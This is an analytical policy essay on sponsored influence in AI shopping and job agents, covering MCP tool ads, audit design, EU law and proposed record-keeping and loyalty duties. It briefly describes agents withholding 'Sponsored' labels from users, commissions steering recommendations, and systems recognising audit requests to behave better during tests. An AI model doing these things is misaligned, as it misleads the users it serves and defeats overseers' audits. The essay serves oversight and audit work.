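OpenAI promises to label ads clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Outsiders can check the first two promises by looking at the screen. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found ChatGPT kept ads apart from its text and below it. The third promise is harder to check, because a biased recommendation can look exactly like an unbiased one. An auditor would have to ask the same questions from many accounts, with and without ads, and compare the answers.

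The separation is worth keeping because a sales pitch within the conversation works better than an ordinary ad. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes two experiments with 2,012 people, in which many more people selected randomly chosen eBooks when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they appeared as sponsored search results. When the researchers offered $1 in exchange for the book, the share of people who accepted did not differ significantly between the two groups, so there was no clear sign that the chatbot had left people with books they valued less.

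Users have some defence against sponsored recommendations while they are still reading the answers themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier tests of these recommendations on twelve models. Asking for a table, in a request of about thirty *tokens* (words or parts of words), removed the effect of sponsorship on every model. The exception was harmful sponsored products, which the paper leaves to policymakers. The defence also depends on the user suspecting a problem and asking for the table, so it does not help someone who has told an agent to go ahead and buy.

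### Ads that only the agent reads

An ad below the answer works only if a person notices it. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect such ads to lose their effect when no person sees the list of options, which gives sellers a reason to advertise to the agent itself.

Some AI agents already choose on a person's behalf. They often reach shops and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A tool sends back text, and its operator can put a paid item in that text. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible MCP connections and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. The true figure may be higher, because many tools require a login.

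The researchers collected 6,499 ads from 226 of these services. Only 9.3% had an explicit label such as "sponsored". About 42% gave none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, including the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad. Almost two-thirds of the links hid where they led.

The ads also changed with what the user seemed to want. When an agent sent the same query twice, about 94% of the ads matched. Adding a sign that the user wanted to buy, without changing the subject, cut the overlap by 40 percentage points. The labelling of each tool's ads stayed the same.

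Even a correct ad label may never reach the user. Suppose a shopping tool returns ten pairs of earbuds to Ana's agent, and the first is a paid placement marked "Sponsored". The agent chooses that pair and tells her that it has the best battery life. The seller has disclosed the payment only to software. EU law requires platforms to show users that an ad is an ad and who is behind it, but this rule is based on the assumption that the user sees the screen where the label appears.

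### Software that writes an ad and finds its audience

Advertisers also delegate choices to AI, and Meta's Advantage+ tools already decide who sees which version of an ad. If a tool writes the versions as well, one system controls both the content and the audience.

Suppose the training centre uses such a system for its welding course. The system makes one picture of a man welding and one of a woman, and shows each to 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

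| | Clicks from men | Clicks from women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a man | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Picture of a woman | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The system drops the second picture because it got fewer clicks, though a gap of two clicks could easily be chance. In the earlier auction example, the best rival scores 0.20. The ad with the remaining picture scores 0.25 for men and wins, but scores 0.15 for women and loses. With the dropped picture, the ad would have scored 0.23 for women and reached them.

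Women are no longer in the audience because of a decision about a picture. The centre never excluded them, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the remaining picture.

Software that picks a version for each person, as Meta's does, could show one picture to men and another to women. The campaign would then reach both sexes, though each ad would reach only one. Whether that counts as skew depends on whether the auditor measures the ad or the campaign. Choosing versions this way also makes a paired-ad audit harder, because the method needs two ads that stay the same except in one respect.

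Allouah and colleagues tested a simple version of this loop, with AI agents as the customers. They recorded how often a buying agent chose each of eight products over 200 trials. They then gave a second AI model these sales shares, an image of the page and one product's features, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing anything. Finally, they reran the 200 trials, changing only the description.

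The product's share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but six of the 24 combinations of product and agent showed large gains, while chance alone would produce about one significant result. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. The seller had not paid for placement or changed the shop's ranking, yet the new wording changed how many customers would receive its product. The test covered one rewrite by one seller, and the gains might shrink if all eight sellers did the same.

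## Which oversight tools work for AI agents

Most tools for overseeing ads and feeds assume that a person sees the item, or that outsiders can get a copy of it. Both assumptions can fail with an AI agent. The agent may read a "Sponsored" tag and never mention it to the user, and it gives its advice in a private conversation, which leaves no public item to archive.

| Tool | What it needs | Whether agents supply it | What would have to change |
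|---|---|---|---|
| Content label | A person who sees the item | Often not | Agents pass the label on |
| Sponsor disclosure | A person who learns of the payment before choosing | Only if the agent repeats it | Agents report payments when they ask for approval |
| Ad repository | A separate item sold as an ad | Yes for ads beside an answer, no for the answer | Archives cover commissions and partnerships |
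| Paired test | Two requests that differ in one respect | Yes, for new accounts | Test accounts get realistic memories |
| Audience-balance metric | Each group's share of the people eligible and the people shown | Only in company logs | Companies count results by group |
| Option without profiling | A useful service without personal data | For some tasks | Users choose what the agent may use for each task |
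| Risk assessment and outside audit | A defined service and a measurable harm | Partly | Assessments cover chats and purchases |
| Researchers' data access | Data that researchers may lawfully see | Very little is public | Researchers get protected access to logs |
| Liability | Evidence of the choice and the harm | Rarely | Companies keep records of choices |

### What EU law already requires

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which puts it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service in that tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

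It is unclear how much of ChatGPT those duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many people use the chat without searching the web. If Ana asks for earbuds and ChatGPT looks them up online, the duties will apply. If it answers from what the model learned in training, OpenAI could argue that they do not. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function because the DSA requires companies to assess risks from "related systems" too.

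The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to *gatekeepers*, large companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from competitors, and its ranking conditions must be fair and non-discriminatory. These duties cover only the services the European Commission has designated. According to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), the French competition authority's opinion on AI agents, the Commission had designated no AI service as of July 2026. The Commission has said that some DMA duties already apply to certain AI technologies and that it will monitor whether it should designate virtual assistants. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could be designated if it meets the thresholds.

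EU consumer law has no such size limit. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business that answers a consumer's search query must clearly disclose any ads among the results and any payment for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a business gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so a shortlist in a chat probably counts. The duty can cover a higher commission paid for a better position, but not an ordinary commission that every seller pays. The rule is harder to apply when an agent buys one product without showing any results. Courts have yet to settle the point, and the Autorité de la concurrence knew of no European case law specifically on AI agents.

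### Labels and sponsor disclosures

Labelling her shopping agent's advice as AI-generated does little for Ana, because she already knows she is using an AI. Labels could still help her judge what the agent finds. If a seller's product photo carries a machine-readable mark, the agent can detect it and warn her that the picture may not show a real product. But Article 50 of the AI Act does not require the agent to pass on a mark from someone else's file.

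Sponsor disclosure has a similar gap. An ad below ChatGPT's answer can carry a label that Ana reads before she decides. If her agent buys from a shop that paid for its position, she needs to see that on the approval screen, for example as "this shop pays us $10 if you buy". A machine-readable tag on each paid placement would help the agent produce that notice. But sellers have a reason to omit the tags because the models in the mock-shop experiment penalized sponsored products, so someone would have to check the tags against payment records.

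AI companies also have commercial partnerships that are not ads. They told the Autorité de la concurrence that their ads run on separate systems and cannot affect answers, but its inquiry produced no comparable finding about partnerships. The Autorité also describes an ad format still in testing, in which clicking an ad starts a conversation with the advertiser. A user could easily mistake the advertiser's replies for the assistant's own recommendations. The DSA's duty to identify ads and advertisers applies to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI could dispute whether the duty covers it.

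### What an ad archive would leave out

From January 2027, OpenAI must publish a repository of the ads in ChatGPT. It will contain only a small part of the commercial advice that ChatGPT gives. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) cites a measurement that ads appear in 10 to 14% of sessions in which users ask for product recommendations. In the other sessions, ChatGPT may still recommend a product, but there is no ad to include in the repository.

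Even for an ad, the entry would omit the conversation that triggered it. Publishing that conversation could reveal a user's illness, debt or plan to leave a job. OpenAI could instead publish how often each ad appeared for broad categories of request, such as headphones or loans, and leave out categories with few users. It could also list the companies that pay it commissions or have partnerships with it, so that auditors know which recommendations to test.

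Ads that reach an agent through an outside tool are harder to archive. The tool's operator sells the placement, and the company that runs the agent may not know about it. A complete archive would therefore need entries from tool operators, most of which are far too small to fall under the DSA's strictest rules.

### A test with 1,000 job searches

Paired tests adapt well to agents, because an auditor can send two requests that differ in one respect and no auction affects the result. In an invented example, auditors ask an agent for engineering jobs 1,000 times. Every request gives the same qualifications, experience, city and target salary, but half come from accounts with men's names and half from accounts with women's names. Before they start, the auditors pick one well-paid vacancy to track. It appears in 200 of the men's 500 shortlists (40%) and 150 of the women's 500 (30%).

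Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 10 points in fewer than one in 1,000 tries, and the 95% interval for the true gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. Since the requests match in everything else, the names caused the difference. The auditors should use many names of each kind, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. It also matters that they picked the vacancy in advance, because a search through 200 vacancies for the largest gap would find one this big by chance about one time in six.

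The result does not show which part of the system treated the names differently. The agent may have written different search terms, the job board may have returned different vacancies, or the model may have filtered the same list differently. To find out, the auditors could give the agent one fixed list of vacancies under both kinds of name. If the gap remains, the model's filtering is causing it. They should also send vague requests and compare the agent's follow-up questions, which can affect the result too.

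The same numbers show a smaller gap on the measure from Meta's housing settlement. Men received 200 of the vacancy's 350 appearances, or 57%, against an eligible share of 50%. The variance of about 7% is within the settlement's looser threshold of 10%, even though women saw the vacancy only three-quarters as often as men. US hiring guidance uses a stricter rule of thumb, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A regulator that adopts a balance metric for job agents would do better to compare rates this way.

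Auditors also have to test the version that people use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their websites and, moments later, through their *APIs*, the connections that software developers use. On average, ChatGPT's website and API had only 12.0% of their displayed web domains in common, and Gemini's had 14.8%. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between requests. When the researchers repeated each question three times on the same website, the answers differed in whether they called a product "the best" for 27 to 40% of the questions. Because of this variation, a single pair of requests shows almost nothing, which is a good reason to send hundreds.

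### When the agent remembers its user

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used logged-out sessions with no history, and the 1,000 job searches would normally come from new accounts too. But a real user's agent may have years of conversations to draw on.

Suppose the test on new accounts finds no gap between men and women. Among real users, however, 40% of the women and 10% of the men have at some point asked the agent about part-time work. The agent shows the full-time vacancy to 20% of people with that memory and to 40% of everyone else:

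- Women: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%
- Men: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40% = 38%

Real women see the vacancy less often than real men, but the test on new accounts does not detect the difference. The agent used an old question about working hours, not anyone's sex, and that question may have concerned a few weeks of caring for a parent.

Copying real memories, changing only the user's name and comparing the results would be a better test, but it would also find nothing here, because a copy with a man's name would keep the question about part-time work. Only a count of what real men and women received would reveal the six-point gap. A thorough audit therefore needs name swaps to detect direct responses to a user's sex and counts to detect indirect ones. The count alone cannot show whether the gap is unfair, because some of these users do prefer part-time work.

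To count results by sex or race, a company has to know or estimate those traits, as Meta did for housing ads. Inferring them from private conversations to check for discrimination would create a sensitive record, so the company should make the estimates only for the audit and report only totals.

### An option without profiling

In the last example, turning off the agent's memory would give everyone the same 40% chance of seeing the vacancy. The DSA's requirement to offer an option without profiling may not apply here, because it covers recommender systems, and it is unclear whether the suggestions in a ChatGPT conversation legally come from one.

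A single switch also suits an agent poorly because different tasks need different information. An agent can find earbuds under $250 without knowing anything else about Ana, but it cannot reorder her usual printer paper without a record of what she bought. To help with her job search, it needs her qualifications but probably not last year's chats. A more useful control would let her choose which information the agent may use for each task.

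Even this control would not remove preferences the model learned in training, such as favoring a particular brand. Its effect would also depend on where the user's history is stored. Sun describes a personal agent that works across many shops and holds a fuller history of the user than any one of them. Turning off profiling at a shop would not affect that record.

### Risk assessments and researchers' access

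OpenAI's risk assessment will have to cover discrimination and consumer protection, among other harms, and an outside auditor will check its compliance. The auditor could use its access to internal data to run both the name-swapping test and the count on real memories, which is the DSA's main advantage over outside tests. But the law does not require OpenAI to run either test, and a company can describe a safeguard at length without measuring its effect, as TikTok did in its risk report.

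A yearly audit could also miss a change introduced by a software update. A company could run the same several thousand test requests before every release and give the auditor all the results. It should also add new requests regularly, because developers could otherwise tune a model to pass the old ones.

The DSA's rules on researchers' access to data will also apply to ChatGPT. On a social network, the right to public data covers millions of posts, but conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the rules on non-public data matter more. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using those rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, reduce traffic to news sites.

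Outsiders can learn which sources AI agents use by asking the agents questions. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, put 550 shopping questions to AI agents, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The authority reports that ChatGPT consulted Reddit, a discussion site, more than any other source, both for discovering products and for the later steps towards a purchase. OpenAI has an agreement for access to Reddit's data, but the test cannot show whether the agreement increased Reddit's share. ChatGPT might use Reddit heavily anyway because it is full of product discussions. To find out, researchers would need results from before and after the agreement, or OpenAI's internal ranking rules.

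### Why liability misses small losses

Liability works best when an agent makes a visible mistake, such as booking a flight for the wrong month. The user notices, has a receipt and can show what the mistake cost.

Users rarely see evidence of hidden steering. If an agent picks earbuds that are $7 worse for Ana because of a commission, she will probably never find out, and no one would sue over $7. Across a million similar purchases the loss is $7 million, enough for a consumer authority or a group of claimants to pursue. They would still need to prove that the commission changed the choice. Courts could order the company to produce its records, but only if it kept them. Companies would have a reason to keep records if the law presumed that an undisclosed payment influenced the agent's choice whenever there was no record of that choice.

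### Recommendation power and independent advice

A regulator also needs to decide what a good recommendation would have been. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses the term *recommendation power* for the position of a company that influences what users notice and choose, and that businesses depend on to reach those users. An AI agent that many people shop through would have this power, even if it sold nothing itself.

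Franck and Peitz compare recommendations with a benchmark of independent advice, which can naturally be read as the advice someone would give with only the user's interest in mind. They list fifteen other objectives that may cause a recommendation to differ from this benchmark, including earning income from sponsored placement, keeping users engaged and learning about their preferences. The benchmark suits ChatGPT particularly well because ChatGPT often recommends products in the first person, with phrases such as "my pick". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that it stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

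A complete, unsorted list of products would be a poor benchmark, because users want a service to narrow the list. In a companion paper, Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, give a simple scoring rule:

score = value to the user − α × price

With α = 1, the rule ranks products by what the user gains after paying. In the earlier earbuds example, the premium pair is worth $200 to Ana and costs $115, for a score of 85. The mid-range pair is worth $150 and costs $72, for a score of 78. An independent adviser would choose the premium pair. If the mid-range seller pays the agent's company a $10 commission, and the company adds it to the score, the mid-range pair wins 88 to 85. Ana then gains $7 less than she would with independent advice.

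An auditor who sees the mid-range pair ranked first can't conclude that the commission is the reason. The agent may have expected faster delivery, or misjudged how much Ana cares about sound quality. Franck and Peitz warn that differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal the cause or prove harm. To test the commission's effect, the auditor would have to run the same request without it.

Sellers' reactions complicate the comparison further. Suppose the mid-range seller is new and leaves the market once it can no longer pay for a good position. If the premium seller then raises its price to $125, Ana would gain $75 from independent advice, less than the $78 she gained under the biased ranking. Franck and Peitz make the general point that a change in sellers' behaviour can reverse a conclusion about harm. This supports examining a market before banning commissions much more strongly than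 it supports letting companies hide them.

The DMA restricts some uses of recommendation power through its rules on ranking, data and transparency, but Franck and Peitz conclude that it does not regulate that power as such. No general rule in the DMA would require a gatekeeper's assistant to give Ana independent advice.

### Records of rejected options

Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose "auditable decision traces", which would record the recommendations an agent received, its intermediate steps and its actions. For Ana's earbuds, such a record could list the search terms, the 40 products found, the 15 the filter removed, the final three, and any payment linked to them. An auditor could then rerun the choice with one detail changed, such as a commission or the order of the list.

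The most useful parts of the record are the inputs, the payments and the result, since a model's written explanation can omit the real reason for its choice. The record would not include the 360 kinds of earbuds that the search tool never returned, so an auditor would need a similar record from the search tool to find out why they were missing.

A full record is a serious privacy risk because someone's searches for jobs, medicines and flats can reveal a lot about their life. Sun warns that an agent with a history from many platforms creates unprecedented privacy risks. Companies could reduce these risks by deleting records after a few months, encrypting them and giving auditors only a random sample without names. They could also store the record on the user's device and keep only a hash of it, which would expose any later alteration without revealing the contents. But a user who lost or deleted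 the record would then have no evidence.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, because an auditor can examine records under a duty of confidentiality. Publishing the records would be riskier, because competitors could copy a company's ranking method and sellers could tailor their product data to it. Publishing only totals, such as how often products with a commission rank above similar products without one, would reveal much less.

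### Agent identifiers

An *agent identifier* would be a signed code, sent with each request, that identifies the company behind the agent and the agent's software version. With it, a shop could match a complaint to a particular version, and an auditor could compare the agent's record of a purchase with the shop's. It would go further than the disclosures that the European Commission already expects from agents in its guidelines.

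Identifiers could also harm users. A shop that recognises an agent might charge its users more, block it in favour of the shop's own assistant, or show it different products. If the code identified Ana as well as her agent, shops could use it to follow her from one site to another, so it should identify only the agent. Auditors' test requests would need to carry the same codes as ordinary requests, or companies could recognise a test and behave better during it.

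### A duty of loyalty to the user

Lawyers, trustees and some financial advisers are *fiduciaries*, meaning the law requires them to put their clients' interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that this duty does not currently apply to conversational AI and proposes designing assistants to meet it. Such an assistant would have to act in users' best interests, disclose conflicts of interest, and not sell or share users' information in ways that harm them.

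*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty of loyalty on the developer, which could not put its own or a third party's interests ahead of the user's. In the professions, such duties restrict self-dealing and require advisers to disclose conflicts and remove them where possible. In the earbuds case, a developer would break the duty if it let the $10 commission decide the choice. A small notice about the commission might not be enough to satisfy the duty.

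A company usually gives its agent a hidden set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user types anything. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that these instructions may also violate loyalty if they conflict with what the user asks for. The paper counts a developer's own definition of harmlessness as a possible interference too, though it would not let loyalty override the law. The claim about harmlessness is harder to accept, because a developer may have good reasons to refuse some lawful requests, such as protecting other people, and a loyalty rule would need to allow that.

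The duty of loyalty would be better suited to an independent agent that Ana pays for than to a shop's own assistant, which has an interest in what she buys. A shop could avoid the conflict by presenting its assistant as a salesperson. The duty would also miss many of the biases that researchers have measured in agents. An agent that accepts the first offer is choosing badly without serving anyone else's interests, and a duty of care would address that more directly. Loyalty to each user would not prevent the gap in the job searches either, because the agent might treat every woman's old question about part-time work as a sincere preference.

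### The case for waiting

There are good reasons not to write new rules yet. Agents that complete purchases were not available in France in July 2026, and less than 5% of French shopping sites' traffic came from AI agents. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* reports that the companies and organisations it consulted mostly want a stable legal framework, because much law already applies and new rules take too long to keep up with the technology. It recommends fully enforcing existing law first and, if more is needed, starting with guidelines and other non-binding measures.

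Early restrictions could also block useful services. In comments to the French inquiry, the International Center for Law & Economics notes that building AI tools into existing products may improve quality and make transactions cheaper. An assistant that already knows a user's calendar and payment details may book a trip faster than a separate one.

Waiting also carries risks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, and some of the businesses consulted expect agents to supply nearly a quarter of French shopping sites' traffic by 2030. As agents store longer histories, users will find it harder to switch, and shops will depend on agents more. A regulator that waited until 2030 would face larger companies and might have no evidence of how their agents had made choices before then.

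The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a duty of loyalty than for record-keeping requirements. Lawmakers can add the duty later, once courts have applied consumer law to a few agents, but they can't recover records that companies never kept. Requiring companies to keep a sample of records under strict privacy limits also would not restrict what an agent may recommend.
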